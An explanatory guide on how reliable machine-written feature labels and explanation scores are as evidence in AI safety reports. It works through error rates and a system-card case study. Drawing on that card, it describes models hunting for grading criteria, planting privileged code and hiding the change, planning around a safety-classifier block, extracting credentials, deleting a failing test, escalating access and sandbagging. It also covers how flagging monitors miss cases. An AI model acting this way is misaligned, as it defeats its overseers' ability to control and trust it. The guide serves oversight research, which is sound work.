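# Checking machine-written feature labels and explanation scores in AI safety reports

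## Background: features, machine-written labels and explanation scores

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what a unit inside a neural network responds to, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". A large language model has too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers have a second language model write the labels. They then compute an explanation score, which measures how well each label predicts its unit's behaviour.

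The labels matter for AI safety because developers have begun to cite labelled features as evidence. A system card is the report on capabilities, tests and risks that accompanies a new model. The one Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes a "strategic manipulation" feature that became active while the model searched a filesystem for files about how its task would be scored. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the label describes the feature accurately.

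### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers. Each number is an activation, and the whole list is an activation vector. A neuron is the unit that produces the number at one fixed position in the list.

Most neurons in a model do not stand for one thing, which makes it hard to read the model neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Neurons that respond to two or more unrelated things are called polysemantic.

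The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few of the concepts occur at once. A shortage of neurons may not be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

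Researchers therefore look for directions in place of neurons. A direction is a fixed set of weights across all the positions in the activation vector, and a feature is a direction or unit whose activation someone tracks and gives a meaning. The common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first model's activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds the features back together:

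Encoder: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Decoder: x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. The weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and c, and the directions dᵢ are learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both the distance between x and its reconstruction x̂ and the total feature activation. The second penalty pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. For one token, the result might be x ≈ c + 6.2 d₈₁₂ + 0.9 d₂₀₄₀, plus a few smaller terms. In this example, feature 812 fires strongly and feature 2,040 fires weakly. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero or above some stated threshold.

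Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in this way. An annotator scored neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 because the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for features, taken over separate ranges of activation strength, was 12.

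Templeton, Conerly and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their dictionaries had up to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. So if no feature fires for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

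Features are less polysemantic than neurons, but they are not fully monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some polysemanticity remained among the weak activations, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that individual features of language models still encode very diverse sets of concepts.

### How a feature gets its label and score

Research groups follow much the same procedure. Suppose feature 812 in the example above is real and a developer wants a label for it.

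1. The developer runs a corpus through the model and records the feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used ten million tokens, in stretches of 256. The corpus for feature 812 is 10,000 passages.

2. The developer collects the activating examples, meaning the passages on which the feature fires. Feature 812 fires in 200 of the 10,000, most strongly in passages like "please don't tell Mum about the party". Some features leave little to collect: in one dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% fired no more than 200 times in the ten million tokens, and 15% never fired.

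3. A selection of the examples goes to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with marks on the active tokens and a note of their strengths. The selection shapes the label. They found that top examples alone, those with the highest activations, tend to produce concise labels that miss the rest of the feature's range, while an even spread across the range can produce labels too broad to mean much. For feature 812 the developer sends the top 20, and in every one somebody is asking for discretion.

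4. The explainer returns a label: "requests to keep a secret".

5. The label goes to the scorer, a language model that has to predict from those words alone where the feature fires in other passages. Bricken and colleagues tested each feature on 60 snippets of nine tokens, which makes 540 predictions. For feature 812 the scorer predicts a high activation on "this stays between us" and zero throughout a train timetable.

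6. A program compares the predictions with the real activations, and the result is the explanation score. In simulation scoring the scorer predicts the activation on every token and the score is usually a correlation. Detection asks only whether a passage activates the feature, and fuzzing asks whether marked tokens fit the label. Feature 812 gets a simulation score of 0.85.

No one has to read any examples. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels this way at $200 per million features.

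### Three error rates

Suppose feature 812 also fires, more weakly, on confidentiality clauses in contracts. The explainer received none of these passages because none was in the top 20. Sorting all 10,000 passages by hand would give the following counts.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage fits the label | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Passage does not fit the label | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
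| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is how often the feature fires on texts that fit the label, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Label coverage is the share of the feature's firings that occur on texts that fit the label, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is how often the feature fires on texts that don't fit the label, here 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.

Two of these figures look respectable, and yet most of the time when feature 812 fires, nobody is asking anyone to keep a secret. The cause is rarity. Only one passage in a hundred fits the label, so a small false-alarm rate on the other ninety-nine produces more firings than the secrets do. Writing h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the share of texts that fit the label:

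label coverage = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

With b at 1%, this gives 40%. If half the passages were requests for secrecy and the other two rates stayed the same, it would give about 98.5%. So a coverage figure holds for the mix of texts it was measured on, and may be far off for a different mix.

The score of 0.85 may not reflect any of this. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI based its first explanation scores, from 2023, on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. If the developer scored feature 812 in the same way, there would be a 94% chance (0.988⁵) that none of the five random excerpts contained a contract clause that activates it.

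A label can be too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has a perfect hit rate because the neuron fires on both dogs, but it is too narrow and covers only two of the three firings. "Animal" covers all three firings, but it is too broad and has a hit rate of one half, since the neuron fires on only three of the six animals. Only "pet" has both full coverage and a perfect hit rate. A wrong label can therefore get a perfect score on either measure alone.

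Label coverage and hit rate also depend on the threshold for firing. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A higher threshold will therefore often raise label coverage, but it can never raise the hit rate, because the same texts fit the label and fewer of them count as firings.

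Published papers rarely use the names "hit rate" and "label coverage". Most use "precision" and "recall", but some swap the meanings of the two words. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so their precision is the hit rate and their recall is label coverage. EleutherAI, a research group that released an open-source labelling library in 2024, uses the words the same way.

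*A is for Absorption* (2024), by contrast, treats the feature as a detector for a concept, in this case the first letter of a word. It reports that SAEs with few active features per token learn "high precision, low recall" features, where recall is the hit rate. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) follows the same convention, so a feature for words starting with S that fires on seven out of ten such words has a recall of 70%. Oikarinen and colleagues show that swapping the truth and the prediction turns every false positive into a false negative, so precision becomes recall.

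Templeton and colleagues use a third set of terms, in which "specificity" is close to label coverage and "sensitivity" is the hit rate. In medical statistics, however, specificity means one minus the false-alarm rate. Readers can identify a rate by its denominator, whatever a paper calls it. The hit rate divides by the number of texts that fit the label, and label coverage divides by the number of firings.

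### From GPT-2's neurons to system cards

Large-scale machine labelling of neurons began in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label and score the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). OpenAI, where they worked, released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons and counted over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the released data. Both counts are well under 1% of the neurons. OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of its explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

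Scores also fell in deeper layers and in larger models. One result suggested that directions are a better unit to explain than neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, while directions that the OpenAI team had optimised to be explainable averaged 0.718. Because the team optimised for the score itself, the gap shows that high-scoring directions exist, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model uses them.

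SAEs supplied millions of directions without optimising for the explanation score. Cost soon stopped being much of an obstacle. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

Developers then began including work on model internals in their safety reports. In September 2025, the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* noted that the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card had introduced audits based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. By April 2026, Anthropic was using named SAE features to flag training transcripts for review, according to the Mythos Preview system card.

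OpenAI had listed the limits of its method in the original announcement:

- Short labels may be unable to describe a neuron whose behaviour is complex. It might be highly polysemantic, or represent a single concept that people have no word for.
- The labels describe which input text activates a neuron and leave out what the neuron does next. One that fires on full stops might be preparing a capital letter, or adding to a count of sentences.
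- The labels describe a correlation, without the mechanism that produces it. Even a high-scoring label could do very badly on texts unlike those used to test it.
- The procedure takes a great deal of computing.

OpenAI also wrote that it had a long way to go before such techniques could surface behaviours like dishonesty.

Only the last item on the list has clearly gone away. SAEs eased the first, though *NeuronScope* (2026) still objects that forcing a single description on a neuron produces vague generalisations. The other two apply to any label written from activating text alone, whether the unit is a neuron or an SAE feature. Feature 812 got its label from passages in which people ask each other to keep secrets. If it fires while a coding agent edits a configuration file, the score of 0.85 is little evidence that the label still holds, and no evidence that the feature affected the edit.

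## Identify the safety claim and the error rate it can tolerate

A feature label needs checking only if a safety conclusion depends on it. A reader can test this by replacing the label with the feature's number and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose a developer writes that a "requests to keep a secret" feature fired while a coding agent edited a configuration file, so the agent knew it was hiding something. With "feature 812" in place of the label, the sentence gives no evidence of what the agent knew, so the conclusion depends on the label. If the developer concludes only that the agent edited the file without permission, the file's history is enough to establish that, and a wrong label would not affect the conclusion.

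The acceptable error rate for a label depends on the kind of claim it supports. A label that is right half the time is good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but far too unreliable to support a claim that the model was deceptive in one of them.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to practise on. Section 4.5, on the model's internals, names more than twenty features, and the alignment assessment's opening summary repeats conclusions drawn from them.

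### How Anthropic monitored training

The "strategic manipulation" reading came from a pipeline that Anthropic ran on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

1. Researchers trained an SAE on one layer of the model, about two thirds of the way through.
2. They listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.
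3. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for the concepts. In a contrastive pair, one text shows the concept and a similar text does not. The researchers used the pairs to find matching SAE features, and added others that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
4. They periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection used to set the threshold.
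5. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers dropped clusters in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
6. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

The contrastive pairs give the labels some support, because separating similar texts is a small test of a feature's meaning. But a search through a large dictionary will find some features that separate a small set of pairs by luck. A better check is how well the chosen feature separates new pairs, which Anthropic does not report. Features that the researchers added by hand may not have been tested on pairs at all.

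The dropped clusters show that these features also fire when a model reads about deception or writes a deceitful character. So even a correct label establishes only that the concept was active in some form. Readers have to check the transcript to determine whether the model was deceiving anyone.

### Three readings that depend on the label to different degrees

In the "strategic manipulation" episode, the transcript contains the commands the model used to search for grading files, and the model eventually found the criteria. Even if the feature had only a number instead of a label, a reader could still learn from the transcript that the model looked for its own grading criteria. The label helped Anthropic find the episode but adds little to the evidence.

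The safety claim depends more on the label in an episode from an internal coding session. An earlier version of the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself after running and commented that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic concedes that this explanation is technically plausible, so the actions could be either tidying up or concealment. Features labelled as strategic manipulation fired during the cleanup, which favours concealment, as does a phrase from an activation verbalizer, a model that turns activations into sentences. Without those two readings, the motive would be unclear.

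In a third episode, the evidence for the safety claim is almost entirely the feature's label. The model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. Anthropic accepts that this was a valid solution but worries that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". Its evidence for that clause is that a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. If the feature also fires on, say, apologies for a missing tool, Anthropic no longer has a basis for the worry.

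The most consequential sentence of this kind is in the summary. Anthropic reports that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion fired during cover-ups, and concludes that earlier versions of the model were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where the visible text was ambiguous. This conclusion goes beyond the labels because it infers what the model knew about its own conduct from which concepts were active.

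Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic takes that step more carefully. In one session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violation fired. Anthropic interprets them as tracking the circumvention of a check, but not as showing that the model thought circumvention was wrong. A reviewer should compare summary sentences with the detailed discussion, where the qualifications often appear.

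### What system cards disclose about labels

For each feature in its figures, Anthropic provides the top activating examples and the top output effects, which are the tokens that the feature's direction makes more likely. In the text and captions of section 4.5, Anthropic does not report an explanation score, hit rate or false-alarm rate for any feature, or say whether a person or a language model wrote the labels.

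Top examples can expose a plainly wrong label, but they are much less useful for catching a label that fits the strongest activations and misses the rest, as happened with feature 812. The 99th-percentile rule doesn't remove this problem, because an activation can be high for a training transcript and still be well below the activations in the displayed examples.

A label that was accurate for one snapshot of a model may also need another check before anyone applies it to the next. Anthropic trained the SAE on one snapshot but analysed several early versions of the model, and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

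A reviewer who can put questions to the developer could start with these:

- Who or what wrote the label, and from which examples?
- Did the feature come from the contrastive pairs or from reading transcripts?
- How strong was the activation compared with the displayed examples?
- Which other features fired as strongly on the same tokens?

The last question matters because many features can be active at once. In Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 300 were active on an average token. If Mythos Preview is similar, someone who picks three features to describe a suspicious moment could choose ones whose labels fit the story. Those labels are good evidence if the three features were the most strongly active, but weak evidence if they ranked far down the list.

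Anthropic's later system cards rely less on named features. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the section on model internals contains no labelled SAE features. Instead, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside an activation verbalizer's short descriptions of the model's activations. Claude grouped the findings into themes, such as "fabrication awareness", and people reviewed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same method and adds a five-point rating of how informative each decoded state is about the model's motives. A reading can be rated highly and still be wrong, because the rating measures relevance. Neither section gives an error rate for the readings.

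The choice of transcripts can also limit a claim, as it does in the two later cards. Anthropic introduces the work on internals as a check on its behavioural tests, which a sufficiently clever model might fool by hiding its intentions. But the investigator received transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A model that hid its intentions well enough to avoid a flag would never have reached the investigator, so even accurate readings provide little evidence about such a model.

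### Four kinds of claim

Most sentences that rest on a label make one of four claims. The table gives an example of each from the Mythos Preview card.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the concept was active | Concealment features fired, so the model was aware of its deception | Label coverage and false-alarm rate on similar transcripts |
| Absence: the concept was not active | No concerning feature fired, so a forbidden search result was an accident | Hit rate, and whether the dictionary contains the concept |
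| Monitoring: a monitor will catch the behaviour | Tracking features can help detect misalignment during training | Hit rate and false-alarm rate, at the behaviour's real frequency |
| Causal: the feature drives the behaviour | The drive to finish a task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk | The result of an experiment that changes the feature |

The chance that a single presence claim is correct is close to the feature's label coverage. Feature 812's coverage is 40%, so most presence claims based on it would be wrong. If a conclusion about one transcript has to be right nine times in ten, coverage must be at least 90% on similar transcripts.

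Repeated firings of the same feature add less evidence than they seem to. Anthropic writes that its techniques "regularly" reveal representations of rule violation and concealment during unwanted actions. Fifty transcripts would be strong evidence if the labeling errors were independent, but a label that is wrong about shell commands is wrong about them in every coding transcript. Several features with separately tested labels would be better evidence than many firings of one feature.

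No relevant feature turned up in two of the Mythos Preview episodes, and Anthropic interpreted the absence differently in each. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning feature was active while it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. In the other, the model deleted a test file that its own changes had broken. The activation verbalizer produced phrases about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, but no feature for grader awareness turned up. Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

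Both conclusions are reasonable because they rest on different evidence about which features the dictionary contained. In the database episode, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared, so the dictionary had relevant features and they worked on that transcript. There is no comparable evidence that it had a feature for graders.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer begins by thinking it equally likely that the broad query was deliberate or accidental. The cheating feature has a hit rate of 80% on deliberate queries and a false-alarm rate of 1% on accidental ones. If it stays at zero, the chance that the query was deliberate falls from 50% to about 17%:

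0.2 / (0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17

With a hit rate of 30%, the chance of a deliberate query falls only to about 41%. If the hit rate is 80% again but the dictionary has only a 60% chance of containing a suitable feature (about the share of London boroughs that had one in Claude 3 Sonnet), the chance of a deliberate query is about 34%. This assumes that if the dictionary lacks a suitable feature, some other feature produces false alarms at the same 1% rate.

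The hit rate also has to be measured on the behaviour that the safety claim covers. A feature that fires when a model already has a forbidden answer might not fire when a model is planning to get one.

Explanations of why a model acted are causal claims, even when they read like descriptions. In another episode, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, as were features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to meet the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. This explanation could be wrong even if all the labels are accurate, because features can be active without affecting the next action. Testing it requires an experiment such as steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken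 a feature and watch what the model does. Anthropic notes that it did not test for a causal effect in the grader-awareness episodes.

### How many flagged transcripts are real cases

A monitoring claim depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and how common the behaviour is. Take a feature with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, both measured on whole transcripts, and a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts. Out of 100,000 transcripts:

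- 100 contain the behaviour, and the monitor flags 80 of them.
- 99,900 do not contain it, and the monitor flags 999 of them.
- The monitor flags 1,079 transcripts in total, and 80 / 1,079, or about 7%, are real cases.

This is the formula for label coverage again, with b now standing for the behaviour's frequency among transcripts. Rearranging it gives the highest false-alarm rate f that a claim can tolerate at a hit rate of h. If at least a share p of the flags has to be real, then:

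f ≤ h·b·(1 − p) / (p·(1 − b))

In this example, the false-alarm rate has to be at most 0.08% for half the flags to be real, and below 0.009% for nine in ten to be real. The second rate is less than a hundredth of the original 1%.

Anthropic reports how often its behavioural monitoring detected several kinds of misconduct, so the calculation can use realistic frequencies, but the 80% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate below are assumptions.

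| Behaviour | Reported frequency | Share of flags that are real | False-alarm rate at which half are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating its access when blocked, in training | 0.2% of episodes | 14% | 0.16% |
| Trying to get round network restrictions, in training | 0.05% of episodes | 4% | 0.04% |
| Clear cover-ups by earlier versions, in coding sessions | Under 1 in a million transcripts | Under 0.01% | Under 0.0001% |

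For the cover-ups, fewer than one in 12,000 flags would be a real case. No plausible improvement to a label would fix that, so a monitor for behaviour this rare needs a second stage that examines each flag.

The 99th-percentile rule in Anthropic's pipeline limits the share of flags that can be correct when the behaviour is rare. If the calibration set resembles the training transcripts, each feature flags about 1% of them, or about 1,000 in every 100,000, however good its label is. If only 100 of those 100,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, at most about 10% of the flags can be correct, even with a perfect feature. With 50 features that fire independently, about 40% of transcripts would receive at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), though the figure would be lower for related features, which tend to fire together.

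The pipeline is still useful for choosing which transcripts to read. In the worked example, a person who reads all 1,079 flagged transcripts finds 80 real cases, while finding 80 by reading at random would take about 80,000 transcripts. This use can tolerate many false alarms because the evidence comes from the transcripts rather than the label. But reporting the number of flags as a finding, as in "strategic manipulation in 1,079 transcripts", would overstate the true number of cases more than tenfold.

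Reading the flags won't find the 20 cases that the monitor missed. In Anthropic's pipeline, the clustering step could lose more if a real case lands in a cluster that looks like fiction. The hit rate of the whole pipeline is therefore the one that matters. Measuring it requires running transcripts with known misconduct through every step and counting how many reach a human reader.

Anthropic ran a useful control for false alarms on its activation verbalizer, but not on its labelled features. In behavioural tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it suspected a test. Applying the same check to about 2,700 turns from 465 transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, Anthropic found such signs in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%. Even if all seven were false alarms, a similar rate in the tests would explain only a small part of the 7.6%. Anthropic adds that false alarms might be more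 common in high-stakes settings like those in the tests, so the ideal control would be real work with equally high stakes. Developers could run the same kind of control on any labelled feature without revealing its activating examples.

### A blinded test of detection

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how auditors cope with false alarms when they do not know which models are sandbagging. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is. A red team trained five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign. The red team could also give any model distracting habits that did not affect its scores, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to find the sandbagging models.

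In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three benign models, so only one of its four flags was correct. The probes detected a sandbagger, but double negatives also triggered them. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

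The false alarms came from suspicious-looking habits that had nothing to do with sandbagging. A feature labelled "deception" could fail in the same way, and a reader could miss the failure if the feature's top activating examples contain no double negatives.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They thought the SAEs showed some promise, but found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them. Knowing the answer makes labels look better than they are, because someone who knows that a model is underperforming can search its active features for labels like "deliberate mistakes" and stop at the first match. Without that knowledge, they would also have to explain why the same label appears in a benign model. The researchers acknowledge that five models, or ten with the practice round, are too few to estimate error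 rates. Deliberately trained sandbaggers may also be harder to catch than ones that arise by accident.

The game's rules are worth copying, whatever its result, because everyone knew the thresholds for winning before the investigation began. The blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. A reviewer of a system card can likewise write down the coverage, hit rate or false-alarm rate that a claim requires before looking at the feature's examples.

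## Work out what the reported score measures

A safety claim needs a hit rate, a label coverage figure or a false-alarm rate, but researchers usually publish an explanation score instead. To tell which of these rates a score can support, a reviewer needs to know its formula and how the researchers chose the test texts.

The choice of texts affects the hit rate and false-alarm rate measured for feature 812's label. Over all 10,000 passages, the label has a hit rate of 80%, a coverage of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Suppose the developer instead tests it on 100 passages on which the feature fires and 100 on which it is silent. About 40 of the firing passages fit the label, so coverage is still 40%. Almost none of the silent ones fit, because only 20 of the corpus's 9,800 silent passages do. The feature therefore fires on nearly every test passage that fits the label, so the hit rate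 appears to be over 99%. The false-alarm rate appears to be about 38%.

This happens with any label. Most explanation scores use texts chosen by whether the feature fires, which preserves label coverage but distorts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Choosing texts by whether they fit the label preserves those two rates but distorts coverage.

### Simulation

The simulation score is usually the Pearson correlation between the scorer's prediction sᵢ for each token and the real activation aᵢ:

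r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions have an exact positive linear relation to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Multiplying all the predictions by ten doesn't change the score, so the predictions can be on any scale.

The term "explanation score" covers several procedures. Bills and colleagues used Pearson correlation, while Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which replaces each number with its rank. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the scorer predicts one number for each text instead of one for each token.

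An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so the correlation depends mainly on whether the scorer picks the tokens where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues point out that predicting only whether the feature is on or off could capture most of the variation. A simple on-off example is therefore a fair guide to how the score behaves.

Suppose a feature fires on 5 tokens out of 100, and all five are "2000". The explainer labels it "years 2000 to 2009", which is too broad. The scorer predicts 1 for every year in that range and 0 for everything else. If it predicts 1 on P tokens, including the five real firings, the formula becomes:

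r = (100·5 − 5·P) / √(5 · 95 · P · (100 − P))

| Tokens from "2001" to "2009" in the sample | Tokens predicted active (P) | Hit rate in the sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 83% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 0.69 |

The feature and its label are the same in every row. If the sample contains no other years, a label that is wrong about nine years out of ten gets a perfect score. Even when half of the scorer's positive predictions are wrong, the correlation is 0.69, which many readers would take as a sign of a fairly good label.

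### Why top and random texts hide broad labels

Researchers commonly run simulation on a mixture of top examples and random texts. Neither group is likely to contain "2005", because the top examples all contain "2000", and there are few random texts, most of which contain no year.

Huang and colleagues make this argument with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Its hit rate is 50% if the two years are equally common in the test. If a share q of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is:

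1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is 0.1%, the chance that the random texts include a "2001" is about 0.5%, so the label would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Adding more random texts raises that chance slowly, and with 100 of them it is still below 10%.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues propose choosing test texts based on the label. For "year 2000 and 2001", half of the test texts should contain "2001", which makes the error immediately visible. They used such texts to measure error rates among high-scoring labels and found that the rates were high.

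Bills and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that a score of at least 0.8 meant that, by GPT-4's assessment, the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". A score of 0.8 does not mean that the label is right 80% of the time.

Simulation is also the most expensive of the common methods. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 test passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated that it cost $3,600 per 100,000 features when the researcher read all the predictions for a passage at once. This requires access to the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Predicting one token at a time raised the estimate to $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices have changed since, but the large gap between methods comes from the number of tokens each one needs. The expense also affects accuracy,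 because it pushes researchers towards small test sets.

### Detection

Detection is an easier task, with one yes-or-no answer per passage. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature did not activate. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each. They put the cost at $588 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B, about a sixth of the cost of the cheaper form of simulation.

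The score is often balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of activating passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

If the scorer applies the label correctly, the share of activating passages it accepts is the label's coverage. Because the passages come from the whole activation range, detection can expose a label that is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "buffer" and related words. A label written from the top-activating examples described buffers as things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74. A label written from examples across the whole range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93.

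Detection is much worse at exposing a label that is too broad. For feature 812, the scorer would accept 40% of the activating passages and reject 99.8% of the silent ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.70. If another 720 of the silent passages were also requests for secrecy, the hit rate would fall from 80% to 10%, but balanced accuracy would fall only to 0.66.

A reviewer can estimate the hit rate from a detection test if the developer reports both shares separately, along with how often the feature fires. Let c be the share of activating passages that fit the label, u the share of silent passages that fit it, and r the share of all passages on which the feature fires:

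hit rate = c·r / (c·r + u·(1 − r))

Suppose c is 90% and u is 5%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.925. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so let r be 0.1%. Out of 100,000 passages, the feature fires on 100, and 90 of those fit the label. Of the 99,900 passages where it is silent, 4,995 also fit. So the feature fires on only 90 of the 5,085 passages that fit the label, a hit rate of 1.8%.

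The scorer may have misjudged some of those 4,995 passages, in which case the real hit rate is higher. But even if the scorer correctly rejects all 100 silent passages, u could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and the hit rate could be under 3%. A detection score from a test of this size therefore cannot support an absence claim.

The false-alarm rate is easier to recover. When few texts fit the label, it is approximately (1 − c)·r, because false alarms are the firings that the label doesn't cover. In the same example it is about 0.01%. This estimate doesn't depend on u, but it depends on the feature firing as often in the transcripts under review as in the test corpus.

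Some papers, such as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use the area under the curve (AUC) instead of balanced accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level for both measures. Since the AUC also compares activating passages with silent ones, it has the same weakness with broad labels.

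Others use plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines its detection score this way. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls its score "average precision", which is a different measure, but its formula is for plain accuracy. Plain accuracy depends heavily on the mix of texts. For feature 812, a scorer that applied the label perfectly would get 57% on EleutherAI's mix of 50 and 20 passages, and 98.6% on the whole corpus. A scorer that ignored the label and always answered "no" would get 98% on the whole corpus.

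### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI drew seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range. In five of them it marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and in the other two it marked, on average, the same number of tokens on which the feature did not fire. The score is again balanced accuracy or AUC, computed over the marked passages. Paulo and colleagues estimated that fuzzing costs $676 per 100,000 features, close to the cost of detection.

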